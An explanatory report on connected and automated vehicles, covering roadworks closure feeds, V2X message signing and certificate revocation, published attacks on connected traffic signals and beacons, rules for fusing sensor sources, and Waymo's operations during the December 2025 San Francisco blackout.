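A cone that stops transmitting is ambiguous as well. The crew may have packed up, the battery may be flat or the phone network may have lost a few messages. The platform needs a rule for how long to wait, and the 2022 resolution didn't set one. An eight-hour closure involves 96 messages at five-minute intervals. If the network loses 5% of them at random, the choice looks like this:

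| Platform removes the closure after | Wrong removals in eight hours | A closure that has ended stays listed for up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 missed message | About 5 | 5 minutes |
| 2 missed in a row | About 0.2 | 10 minutes |
| 3 missed in a row | About 0.01 | 15 minutes |

Waiting for three missed messages before removing a closure from the list seems worthwhile, since ten more minutes of a stale warning would do little harm, while removing a closure that is still in place could be dangerous. Actual message losses would be less random, because a cone in a valley with poor reception might fail to deliver many messages in a row.

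Closures that nobody reports are a bigger problem. DGT (2022) counted more than 10,000 roadworks a year, producing more than 100,000 incidents. If crews reported 95% of those incidents, about 5,000 a year would go unreported. Since June 2026, Spanish rules have required those responsible for works to report the start and end electronically, but doing so with a connected cone was voluntary under the 2022 resolution. A fire crew that closes a lane after a crash may have more urgent things to do than report it.

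The effect on the car depends on what it infers from silence. If c is the chance that a stretch of road has a closure and k is the share of closures that crews report, the chance of a closure when no notice has arrived is approximately

c × (1 − k)

Suppose that 1 stretch of road in 1,000 is closed. In a region where crews report 99% of closures, a stretch with no notice has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being closed. In a region where they report 20%, the chance is about 1 in 1,250, or 80 times higher. A developer who tuned a car in the first region would have good reason to let it drive less cautiously when no notice arrived, but the same setting would be dangerous in the second.

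A driving model can learn to rely on closure notices without anyone intending it. If its training data come from a region where 990 of every 1,000 closures have a notice, only ten of every 1,000 can teach it to react to cones alone, and it could do well in testing without learning to. Developers can counter this by deleting notices at random during training, which forces the model to use the cameras. An agency can help by publishing which roads its reports cover, so that a car can distinguish a road with no reported closures from one that nobody monitors.

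Spanish law already requires human drivers to respect a lane closure even if they get no digital alert or the alert disappears while the cones are still up, OKDIARIO explains. Temporary signs outrank traffic lights and fixed signs, while the digital notice only informs drivers.

### The case for cooperative roads

Kenney argues that a car's cameras, lidar and radar can measure only what is in their line of sight and give only indirect evidence of what another driver intends. V2X radio reaches around corners, works at longer range and can carry a vehicle's planned path. He presents it as a complement to sensors and cites a USDOT estimate that V2X addresses 80% of crash scenarios. That estimate counts the types of crash in which a message could help, so it is an upper limit, not a forecast.

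USDOT calls the technology tested, proven and ready to deploy. Its figures come from trials such as these:

| Place | What drivers received | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Columbus, Ohio | School-zone speed warnings | Compliance with the limit rose from 18% to 56% |
| Interstate 80, Wyoming | Work-zone alerts on a tablet | About 56% slowed down or left the road |
| Cleveland, Ohio | Warnings of pedestrians, in 24 buses | Reaction time fell from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds |
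| Connecticut | Digital hazard alerts through a central server | Up to 90% lower risk of hitting roadside workers |
| Indiana | Trucks with warning signs, plus navigation alerts | About 80% less hard braking |

The effects were all in the same direction, and some were large. But every trial measured human drivers, who may have been distracted or speeding, which robotaxis seldom are. Alerts that work by getting a driver's attention may therefore add little for a car that is already monitoring the road. Most of the trials also measured behaviour rather than crashes, and in Wyoming some drivers would have slowed for the roadworks anyway. The Indiana and Connecticut trials did not depend on direct radio from roadside units.

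Evidence on crashes is stronger for queue warnings, which tell drivers that traffic ahead has stopped. According to the 2026 USDOT report, crashes fell by 56% and near-crashes by 69% after a system in Minneapolis had run for two years. Such systems usually use roadside signs, so the result supports warning drivers early but doesn't show that the warnings have to come by radio.

### The case for vehicles that need no help

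Developers such as Tesla that prefer self-sufficient vehicles argue that a driverless car must be able to drive safely without roadside messages, because some roads will always lack a transmitter and some transmitters will fail. In their view, once a car can do that, the messages help in only a minority of situations, while the receiver adds cost and gives attackers another way in. Money spent on the car's own abilities helps it on every road.

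The history of the US band gives this argument some support, since a company that relied on V2X would have had to rebuild its plans after 2020. Waymo's low crash rate also gives it some support, because it comes from US cities where few junctions have a roadside unit. Waymo's record on closed lanes supports the argument less, because its cars kept entering them in 2026 and road agencies often had advance information about the closures.

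Both sides accept that the car has to cope when no message arrives. They disagree about how much a message adds to a competent car, and no published trial has measured that by running the same automated vehicle with and without V2X. A car can often compensate for a hidden traffic light by slowing until the view clears, so part of the benefit of a message would be shorter journeys rather than fewer crashes. Slowing in time is harder when a closed lane lies beyond a bend on a fast road.

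USDOT's ranges for hardware, installation and signal upgrades add up to between $4,100 and $26,250 per junction, before any new cabling. For 60,000 junctions, the initial bill would be roughly $250 million to $1.6 billion. Upkeep in the Washington State project was $2,000 to $3,000 a year, so ten years of it could cost more than the installation. Certificates also have to be renewed, because USDOT found that expired ones repeatedly interrupted the processing of messages.

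A published feed of roadworks needs no new equipment at junctions, and a robotaxi company could use it through the data connection its cars already have. It also covers closed lanes, which self-sufficient cars have handled worst. The feed's value depends on crews reporting promptly, and on software that doesn't take an empty list to mean the road is open.

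## What a signed message proves

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast something in the format of a closure notice or a traffic-light message. V2X systems use digital signatures so that cars can reject the forgeries. But a car that acts on a radio message relies on four separate claims:

1. Nobody has altered the message since the sender signed it.
2. The sender holds a valid credential.
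3. The sender is where the message places it.
4. The content of the message is true.

A signature supports only the first two.

### Signing and checking

The sender has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. To sign a message, its software computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the message changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The sender broadcasts the message with the signature and a certificate, a small file in which an approved authority confirms that the public key belongs to an enrolled device. The message is not encrypted, because every car nearby needs to read it.

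Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the system designed for the United States. A receiving car makes roughly these checks:

1. It verifies the authority's signature on the certificate and follows the chain of authorities up to a root certificate that it already stores.
2. It checks that the certificate has not expired and is not on a list of revoked devices.
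3. It recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. It compares the time in the message with its own clock.

Equipped cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, so a car with 100 others in range may have to check 1,000 signatures a second.

The second claim depends on which authorities the receiver trusts. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an industry association, found no commonly accepted certificate policy for direct V2X in the United States or Canada. If two devices get certificates from providers that do not trust each other's root, neither can trust the other's messages. A car could then discard a true warning from a genuine roadside unit. The European Union avoided this problem by setting one policy centrally.

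### Twenty certificates a week

A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to follow. Someone with receivers at several junctions could match the certificates and reconstruct the car's journeys. Most cars have a single registered owner, so those journeys could often be linked to a person. According to Kenney, the privacy goal is to make it impossible to link two messages that a car sends more than a few minutes apart.

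An early US trial gave each car a separate certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year. Most went unused because cars spend most of the day parked. Many cars also cannot connect often enough to fetch new certificates, so a car might need to store three years' worth, more than 300,000. Brecht and colleagues propose giving each car fewer certificates, with at least 20 valid at the same time for one week and the car switching between them. At 20 a week, that comes to 1,040 a year for each car and about 300 billion a year for 300 million vehicles. The largest comparable system they knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion a year.

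A car that drives ten hours a week and switches certificates every five minutes will use each of that week's 20 certificates about six times. An eavesdropper could link the messages signed with the same certificate, but only within that week.

Having 20 valid certificates at once also lets a compromised device pose as 20 cars. If a car treats a traffic jam as real once five others have reported it, one device could send all five reports, each with a valid signature. *CATS* (2025), a paper on trust between cooperating vehicles, lists such false identities among the three main threats to V2X, along with false information and flooding the channel with messages.

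### Finding and removing a bad device

Misbehaviour detection is the search for devices that send wrong messages, whether through malice or a fault. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position as 3 m to the left of where it really is. In a country that drives on the right, that could place it in the oncoming lane and set off collision warnings in the cars coming towards it. The system would respond in stages:

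1. Cars that receive suspicious messages send copies in an encrypted report to a body called the misbehaviour authority.
2. The authority looks for patterns and asks the organisations that issued the certificates whether different reports concern the same device.
3. If it concludes that a device is misbehaving, the system stops issuing certificates to it and adds it to a revocation list.
4. Other cars obtain the list and ignore the device's messages.

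The authority needs help with the second stage because the design divides knowledge between organisations, so no single one can work out which certificates belong to which car.

A car with a three-year supply holds 3,120 certificates, too many to list individually. Each certificate therefore contains a linkage value, which combines numbers from two separate organisations:

linkage value = p₁ ⊕ p₂

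The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each organisation calculates its p from a secret seed s, which it replaces every week by hashing the old one. In simplified form:

s(next week) = H(s(this week))

The hash function H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. To revoke a device, the authority publishes the device's two seeds for the current week. Any car can then calculate the device's linkage values for that week and all later weeks, but not for earlier ones. One entry on the revocation list blocks thousands of certificates and keeps the owner's past journeys private. But if the device continues transmitting, anyone with the list can follow it from then on.

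The list still has a size limit. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, which take up about 400 kilobytes. That is enough to revoke one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If one in 1,000 needed revoking, the list would have 300,000 entries, and a car with the minimum storage could keep only a thirtieth of them. The designers suggest labelling entries by place or severity so that each car keeps the most relevant ones. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls frequent updates of such lists impractical for moving vehicles because they use too much bandwidth.

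Cars could pass the list to one another. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the whole Zurich area this way within a few hours. But the method depends on equipped cars meeting, which is very rare while few cars have radios. *CATS* describes an alternative that needs no list, in which certificates work only after the car receives a short activation code, and the system withholds the code from revoked devices. Cars then need regular contact with the system, and one that had been out of coverage for too long could not send valid messages until it reconnected.

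Brecht and colleagues leave the detection methods to other researchers. *CATS* summarises several, of two broad types. In one, cars rate each other's reliability and share the ratings. In the other, a car checks whether the data are plausible, for instance whether a reported vehicle moves consistently from one message to the next, or whether it should be visible. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a detection layer because signatures don't verify that content is true.

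Detection errors would affect many honest owners. If a method wrongly flagged one car in 10,000 each year, a fleet of 300 million would have 30,000 false revocations, three times as many as the minimum storage holds. A revoked device can be restored only by wiping it and repeating its original secure set-up, which would probably require a workshop visit.

### Four difficult cases

| Case | Unaltered | Valid credential | Position correct | Content true |
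| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen roadside unit announcing a false closure | Yes | Yes, until revoked or expired | Perhaps not | No |
| Yesterday's green-light message, replayed | Yes | Yes, if the certificate is still valid | Perhaps not | No longer |
| Car with a faulty position sensor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jamming | No message to check | No message to check | No message to check | No message to check |

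**A stolen roadside unit** can keep signing messages with its own keys, so the thief does not need to break any cryptography. If the thief sets it up elsewhere without changing its messages, a car can detect that the junction layout in them does not match its own position. Tampering with a unit and leaving it in place is harder to detect, because its position is correct and only the content is false.

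To avoid expired certificates, USDOT suggests that the agency either download three years' worth in advance or check their status every week. The first option can make theft worse, because a stolen unit could hold valid certificates for up to three years. Other cars would then depend on the agency to report the theft and on the revocation list to reach them. Weekly checks take more work but leave a thief with fewer valid certificates.

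**A replayed message** is a genuine message that someone has recorded and rebroadcast. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* lists certificate expiry and timestamps as the defences. The timestamp gives most of the protection, because a certificate valid for a week could let a recording pass for up to seven days. A car that rejects any traffic-light timing message more than a second old would reject a recording of yesterday's green light.

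Someone could instead relay a fresh message to another part of town within that second, and both the signature and the timestamp would pass. But direct V2X has a short range, so a car that receives a message from a sender supposedly 5 km away has good reason to reject it. This check supports the third claim without using the signature. It requires the car to know its own position, and the timestamp check requires an accurate clock. Many devices get both position and time from satellites, so a false satellite signal could undermine both checks at once.

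**A faulty sensor** can put wrong data into messages with valid signatures. If a fault makes a car's position wrong by 3 m, the car sends the same messages as one whose owner falsified the position. The misbehaviour authority may not need to know whether the cause is a fault or fraud, since other cars should ignore the messages either way. Intermittent errors are harder to handle. Tall buildings can distort satellite positions for every car in a street, so many cars might briefly seem to misbehave. A witness with a wrong position could also report a car whose position is right. Requiring reports from several places and days would reduce such mistakes, but it would give a malicious device more time to send false messages.

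**Jamming** drowns out genuine messages with radio noise. The jammer needs no credential, so signatures provide no protection. *CATS* cites methods that detect flooding from abnormalities in the radio signal, but notes that defending effectively against every kind is difficult in a wireless network.

A car can notice that messages are missing if its map shows that a junction has a roadside unit. If interference normally destroyed a fifth of the unit's timing messages at random, the chance of losing ten in a row, or a full second's worth, would be about 1 in 10 million, so that silence would be strong evidence of a problem. The cause could still be a lorry in the way or a broken transmitter. Whatever the cause, the car has to proceed on its sensors. If the junction may never have had a unit, the car can infer almost nothing from the silence.

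### One car against the traffic lights

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of false data in properly signed messages. They targeted I-SIG, a system developed with US government funding that uses position and speed messages from approaching cars to time traffic lights. In trials at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6%.

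The researchers assumed that the certificate system worked perfectly. Their attacker controlled one car's radio and could not impersonate another car, but could report a false speed and position. They tried every option for false data in simulated traffic to find the worst outcome. Then they built attacks that worked within realistic limits and tested them on a model of a real junction, using traffic they had counted from an hour of video.

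With the system's default settings, one car's false data raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. If delay without I-SIG is 100, the system reduces it to 73.4, and the attack raises it to about 123:

73.4 × 1.681 ≈ 123.4

The junction was therefore 23.4% worse than it would have been without the system. This is surprising because the algorithm typically weighs more than 100 vehicles at once. Chen and colleagues traced the result to a limit the developers had placed on how far ahead the algorithm looked, because the roadside computer has only about five to seven seconds to produce a plan. With that limit, the last car to arrive could determine the whole plan.

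A faster computer would not remove the problem entirely. Until about 95% of cars have radios, I-SIG has to estimate where the other cars are from the messages it receives, and one car's false data could distort the estimate. In a simulation of this mode, the queue for a left turn overflowed its lane and blocked an entire approach. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years, and US deployment has barely begun since.

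The study is old, covers one design and took place entirely in software. The project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, explains that recruiting hundreds of real vehicles would have been too costly and ethically questionable. The attack was meant to cause congestion, not collisions, and its effect was limited because the signal hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times that false data cannot override.

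In such an attack, the roadside unit's timing messages would accurately describe lights that were serving traffic badly, so a car checking them against its cameras would find nothing wrong. The false information would have entered earlier, in data from another car. Chen and colleagues recommend more robust algorithms, more powerful roadside computers, and checking vehicle data against sensors that the road authority controls. A detector in the road surface could show, for example, that a reported car does not exist.

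### Flaws in Spain's connected beacons

Researchers have a widely sold device to examine in Spain's V-16 breakdown beacon. Vodafone's *250,000 IoT beacons light the way to better Spanish road safety* (2025) reports that by April 2025 customers had bought more than 250,000 connected Help Flash beacons, made by the Spanish company Netun Solutions.

In November 2025 the security researcher Luis Miranda Acebedo reported a flaw in one version of the beacon to INCIBE-CERT, Spain's cybersecurity response centre. *CVE-2025-65855* (Miranda Acebedo, 2025) records that the centre declined to assign the flaw an official identifier but allowed him to publish it. MITRE, the US organisation that runs the main international register of software flaws, assigned one in December. The beacon did not properly check who was supplying new software or whether the manufacturer had signed it, and every unit had the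 same built-in network credentials. Miranda Acebedo recommends separate credentials for each beacon, a secure connection for updates and signed software.

La Voz de Ibiza's *What is the risk of V16 beacons* describes the vulnerabilities as serious. The security company's database entry *PT-2025-51840 · Netun Solutions · Helpflash Iot* (Positive Technologies, 2025) rates the flaw as medium, at 6.6 out of 10. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an attacker could take over the beacon completely but would need brief physical access to it. Most beacons are kept in glove compartments, so tampering with thousands of them would be laborious. The greater risk may be a seller who alters beacons before anyone buys them.

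According to the Spanish site Threevector, the same researcher also found that the beacon sends its data without encryption. This is a privacy problem because the data include a stranded driver's location, but it does not by itself show that an outsider could fake a breakdown alert. Ordinary V2X messages are also unencrypted, and their signatures protect them from alteration. Whether an outsider could fake a beacon's alert depends on whether the receiving platform can authenticate the sender.

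Netun Solutions (2025) explains that its own platform automatically and anonymously forwards data from its connected beacons to the traffic authority. A tampered beacon could report a false breakdown or fail to report a real one. An intruder in the platform might be able to fake or block reports from every beacon it serves.

### One street or a whole fleet

A false sign deceives only vehicles that pass it. On a road carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, 3,000 will pass a sign that stays up for two hours, and many of their drivers will recognise that it is false. If 1% of vehicles have V2X radios, a compromised roadside unit in the same spot reaches 30 vehicles over the same two hours. A false entry in a company's map or traffic feed can reach every car in the fleet within minutes, which for Waymo is about 4,500 cars.

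| What the attacker controls | Who receives the false information | Who can correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sign | Vehicles that pass it | A road crew |
| A roadside unit | Equipped vehicles within a few hundred metres | The road agency |
| A beacon maker's platform | Drivers across the country who use the traffic data | The maker or the traffic authority |
| A robotaxi company's map or feed | The company's whole fleet | The company |
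| The credential system | Every device that trusts it | The organisations that run it |

A false closure in Madrid makes no difference to a car in Seville, even if the car receives it. But an attacker who controls the feed can add false closures or remove genuine ones in both cities without visiting either, whereas someone who puts up a false sign has to stand in the street and may appear on a camera. A central feed can also spread a correction as quickly as an error, if the operator notices the error. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its maps faster than any road crew could have replaced signs.

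An intrusion into the credential system would have the widest reach, because it could enable false messages or revoke large numbers of honest devices, cutting them off from the network. Brecht and colleagues limit the damage by dividing the power to revoke, so that a compromised revocation service can affect only the devices assigned to it. They also let a group of independent bodies, called electors, vote to replace a compromised root authority. 5GAA's draft policy for North America would have five electors and require three votes, so two electors could fail without blocking a decision or forcing one through.

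Separate credential systems with no mutual trust would contain an intrusion even better, since one provider's customers would reject a forged certificate from another. But cars with different providers would also reject each other's true messages, which is the problem 5GAA wants to solve.

Brecht and colleagues report a risk assessment that concluded that hacking the credential system would pose no direct risk to life. It assumed that V2X messages would only warn drivers and would never control a car by themselves. The main danger it identified was that drivers would tire of false warnings and switch the equipment off. The conclusion does not apply to a robotaxi that brakes or changes lanes because of a message, since there is no driver to judge whether the message makes sense. 5GAA's draft policy states that its certificates are not intended for uses that could lead directly to death or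 injury. Its examples are nuclear plants, aircraft navigation and weapons. The clause reads like a standard limit on liability, but taken literally it could also exclude a car that steers by signed messages.

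## Combining sources that can disagree or fail together

A camera can miss a cone behind a lorry, a map can be out of date, and a message with a valid digital signature can be false. A human driver uses judgement when sources conflict, but a robotaxi needs rules in its software. Those rules must also allow for a single event that disables several sources at once.

### What a missing report means

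Each source provides good evidence about some cues and poor evidence about others, so the absence of a report doesn't always mean the same thing.

| Source | Best evidence about | If it reports no cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and lidar | Signs, cones and people in view | There is probably none, if the view is clear |
| Stored map | Permanent signs and the lanes they govern | There may still be a temporary one |
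| Radio | The state of a light, and closures that crews have reported | There may still be one, unless the car knows that reports cover this road |
| Remote staff | The meaning of an unusual scene | Nobody has answered yet |

A vehicle's software needs to distinguish at least three results from each source: a cue, no cue, and no information. If it counted every missing report as "no cue", it would treat a blocked camera as proof that a junction is clear.

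The car also uses the sources at different stages. It normally fuses its own sensor data first. A map entry or radio message usually describes a particular lane or traffic light, so the software can compare it with what the sensors detect. Remote staff come last, because they respond only when the car requests help.

### Stopping on one report or on two

Take an invented car with two channels for detecting stop cues, such as a camera and a radio receiver. Each channel misses 1% of genuine cues and reports a false one at 0.1% of the places that have none. If their errors are independent, the results depend on the rule for combining them:

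| Rule | Missed cues | False stops | To cause a false stop, an attacker must | To hide a real cue, an attacker must |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use one channel | 1% | 0.1% | Deceive that channel | Deceive that channel |
| Stop if either reports a cue | 0.01% | About 0.2% | Deceive one channel | Deceive both |
| Stop only if both report a cue | About 2% | 0.0001% | Deceive both | Deceive one channel |

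If each channel independently misses 1% of cues, a car that stops when either channel reports a cue misses only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of them. But it also stops needlessly whenever either channel reports a cue that isn't there, so it makes nearly twice as many false stops as a car with one channel. A car that stops only when both channels report a cue makes almost no false stops, but it misses nearly twice as many cues as a car with one channel.

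The two rules produce different behaviour only where the channels disagree. Suppose the car passes a million places and 1% of them have a real stop cue. The channels will disagree at 198 of the 10,000 places with a cue and at 1,978 of the 990,000 without one, so only about 1 disagreement in 11 involves a real cue. Stopping at every disagreement prevents 198 missed cues but causes 1,978 false stops. This is worthwhile if a missed cue is more than about ten times as harmful as a false stop.

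Stop cues are much rarer on freeways. If 1 place in 1,000 has one, a missed cue would have to be about 100 times as harmful as a false stop to justify stopping whenever the sources disagree. A false stop is also more dangerous on a freeway because the traffic behind is moving faster.

Error rates measured in ordinary driving don't account for an attacker, who will choose whichever channel is easier to deceive. If the car stops when either the camera or the radio reports a stop cue, one forged radio message is enough to halt it. If it needs both reports, an attacker could hide every stop cue by jamming the radio, unless the software treated the jammed channel as giving no information and relied on the camera.

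### Voting among three sources

A third channel with the same error rates would allow a majority vote. The car would then miss about 0.03% of cues and make false stops at 0.0003% of places without a cue, both much lower than with one channel. An attacker would have to deceive two channels to cause either error. But cars rarely have three separate sources for the same cue; for example, only the cameras can read a worker's paddle.

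Developers can instead run several models on the same camera image. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three neural networks that classify signs. Under majority voting, the system gives no output if the three networks choose three different signs. An alternative, soft voting, adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign:

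score of sign j = w₁g₁ⱼ + w₂g₂ⱼ + w₃g₃ⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is the probability that network i assigns to sign j, and wᵢ is the weight of that network. In an invented case with three equally weighted networks, one assigns 95% to a limit of 20 and 3% to a limit of 70, while the other two favour 70, by 50% to 45% and by 55% to 40%. A majority vote would choose 70, but soft voting would choose 20 because the probabilities for 20 add up to 1.80 and those for 70 to 1.08.

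Gao and colleagues set the weights by the risk of each network's typical mistakes, calculated as probability times severity. Misreading a limit of 20 as 70 could make a car speed, whereas confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing still makes it drive more carefully. Their method reduced severe errors, and the combined system coped better than single networks with images that the researchers had altered to fool them. They caution that the probability a network assigns to its answer may not match how often it is right.

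All three networks still receive the same picture, so if mud or a bus hides the sign, they do little better than one network would. If the sign is on a billboard, all three may read it correctly, but none will establish that it doesn't apply.

### When two sources contradict each other

If the camera detects a red light but a radio message indicates green, the car should stop. Stopping usually causes a short delay, while obeying a wrong green could put the car in front of cross-traffic. If the camera detects green and the message indicates red, stopping is again the cautious choice, but drivers behind will not expect it. The software can look for more evidence, such as whether cross-traffic is moving.

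A dark traffic light with a green radio message is a different kind of conflict. The controller might be running its normal programme while the lamps have failed, so the message could accurately report what the controller is doing. Drivers without a receiver see only dark lamps and will treat the junction as a four-way stop. The car has to do the same, because drivers who don't know it has right of way may not yield.

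If the map contains a stop sign and the cameras detect none, someone may have removed the sign or a branch may be hiding it. Stopping once at a quiet junction and reporting the mismatch does little harm, but every car in the fleet will repeat the stop until someone corrects the map.

Slowing down helps with most conflicts because it gives the car time to collect more evidence. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, slowing from 30 to 15 mph cuts a car's stopping distance on dry asphalt from about 26 m to about 10 m, so the car can get much closer to a doubtful sign before it has to decide what to do.

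### Failures with a shared cause

Adding a second source helps most when the two fail independently. Suppose that each of two channels fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With q as the failure rate of each channel, the chance that both fail is

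βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term, for failures with a shared cause, is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second, for failures that coincide by chance, is about 0.9 in a million. The two channels therefore fail together about 51 times in a million uses, even though 95% of each channel's failures are unrelated to the other's.

| Invented case | Both fail, per million uses |
| --- | --- |
| Each fails once in 1,000, no shared causes | 1 |
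| Each fails once in 1,000, 1% of failures shared | 11 |
| Each fails once in 1,000, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Each fails once in 10,000, 5% of failures shared | 5 |

Making each channel fail a tenth as often cuts joint failures only tenfold, whereas it would cut them a hundredfold if the channels shared no causes of failure. A third channel would not prevent any of the 50 shared failures if the same cause disabled it too.

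Testing each channel separately can't reveal the share of failures they have in common. In the 5% case, even a joint trial of 10,000 uses would have about a 60% chance of producing no joint failures, so a clean result would be weak evidence of independence. A developer would need about 59,000 uses for a 95% chance of observing at least one joint failure.

Many possible causes can make an automated vehicle's information sources fail together. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar. A false satellite signal can corrupt the car's position and its clock. A phone-network failure can cut off the roadworks feed and the remote staff. Remote staff also depend on the car's cameras, so they can't see a cone that is hidden from all of them.

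### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. According to PG&E, the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

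Waymo at first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential. Three weeks later it released the figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. According to the filing (Waymo, 2026), the cars had little trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Cars that had asked for help waited at the junctions until somebody replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

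The commission counts a stoppage when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 pm in the affected area, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars it was operating there. Some official and press accounts treat each stoppage as a separate car and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars, just over 60 of them.

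The failure rate at dark signals can't be calculated from these numbers. The 1,593 stoppages include some caused by ordinary congestion, and the 7,000 crossings may include some by cars that first waited several minutes for an answer. Waymo also cautions that, without an expert review of each event, it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

The power cut also made it harder to deal with the stoppages. Waymo had begun returning cars to their depots at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders to report blocked streets, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, according to an account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026 by SFCTA, the county transport authority.

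Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because Waymo's managers were responsible for staffing, but the rule that a car should wait for a reply was part of its software.

### Why the requests piled up

A company can serve a large fleet with few remote staff because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, or 50 requests a minute in total. If the requests are independent, the number in any minute will usually be within about 14 of that average, and staff who can answer 75 a minute will almost always keep up.

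A blackout makes the requests depend on one another. If 800 of the cars enter the dark area and each asks once for every five minutes of driving, they alone generate 160 requests a minute. The queue grows until the cars spend so much time waiting that they ask less often. With w as the average wait in minutes, it settles when requests match capacity:

800 / (5 + w) + 2,200 / (60 + w) = 75

The wait works out to about 13 minutes. At any moment, nearly three-quarters of the 800 cars would be standing still. If all cities share one queue, the other 2,200 cars would also wait 13 minutes, even though the traffic lights in their cities are working. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to about two minutes.

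These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its request rate. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrived might release a car that had nowhere to go. Smith suggests that the company may need to treat the stopped cars as one connected problem. He wrote before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he also raised the possibility that phone service had failed or that the cars were rejecting every suggestion. Waymo's account supports the explanation that requests exceeded capacity, but doesn't show whether poor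 sorting made the delays longer.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. A Waymo manager explained at the hearing that the company can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there can cross without asking (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the invented example, marking the region would remove most of the 160 requests a minute, and no realistic increase in staff could match that as cheaply.

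A regional notice can be wrong, and it makes every car in the area less cautious at once. It also can't describe each junction. During the blackout, city technicians used generators to keep the lights running at several locations, and parking control officers directed traffic by hand at others, according to the city transport agency SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025). A car that treated the whole region as dark could have driven through a working red light after a brief stop, or ignored an officer. A car should therefore use the notice only to explain a light that its cameras already show is dark.

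### Whether roadside radios would have had power

A roadside radio unit usually shares its power supply with the traffic signal, so an outage that darkens the lights can also stop the unit from sending cars instructions for the junction. Econolite, which sells backup power for signals, says V2X equipment at junctions needs uninterrupted power and presents the signal's batteries as the way to provide it.

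Backup batteries would have helped for a limited time. The Texas transport department's manual *Uninterruptible Power Supply/Battery Back-up (UPS/BBU) System* gives a running time of four to six hours for a typical junction with LED lamps and four 12-volt batteries. If every junction in San Francisco had been equipped this way when the outage began at 1:09 pm, the batteries would have run out between about 5 pm and 7 pm. Waymo's requests surged at about 5 pm.

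Many of the city's lights went dark, so their backup was missing, exhausted or faulty. A roadside unit on the same supply would have gone off with them. No published account establishes how many units were in the affected area or what powered them, so it is unknown whether any could have sent a message. Probably few could have at the junctions where cars needed help.

The radio and the lamps would then have failed from the same cause, and the 5% in the earlier example would be far too low. An agency could give the radio its own battery, which would last much longer because it would not have to run the lamps. It could also send a regional notice over the mobile network, but that would work only if the phone masts had their own power.

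If the car's map includes the roadside unit, a missing radio signal also gives the car some information. A dark traffic light with no radio signal suggests a power cut, while a dark light with normal messages suggests failed lamps. The car should treat the junction as a four-way stop in either case, but only a power cut is a reason to expect the next junction to be dark too.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

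Remote staff can also give prompt but wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The bus was facing the car on an undivided road, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, the car asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

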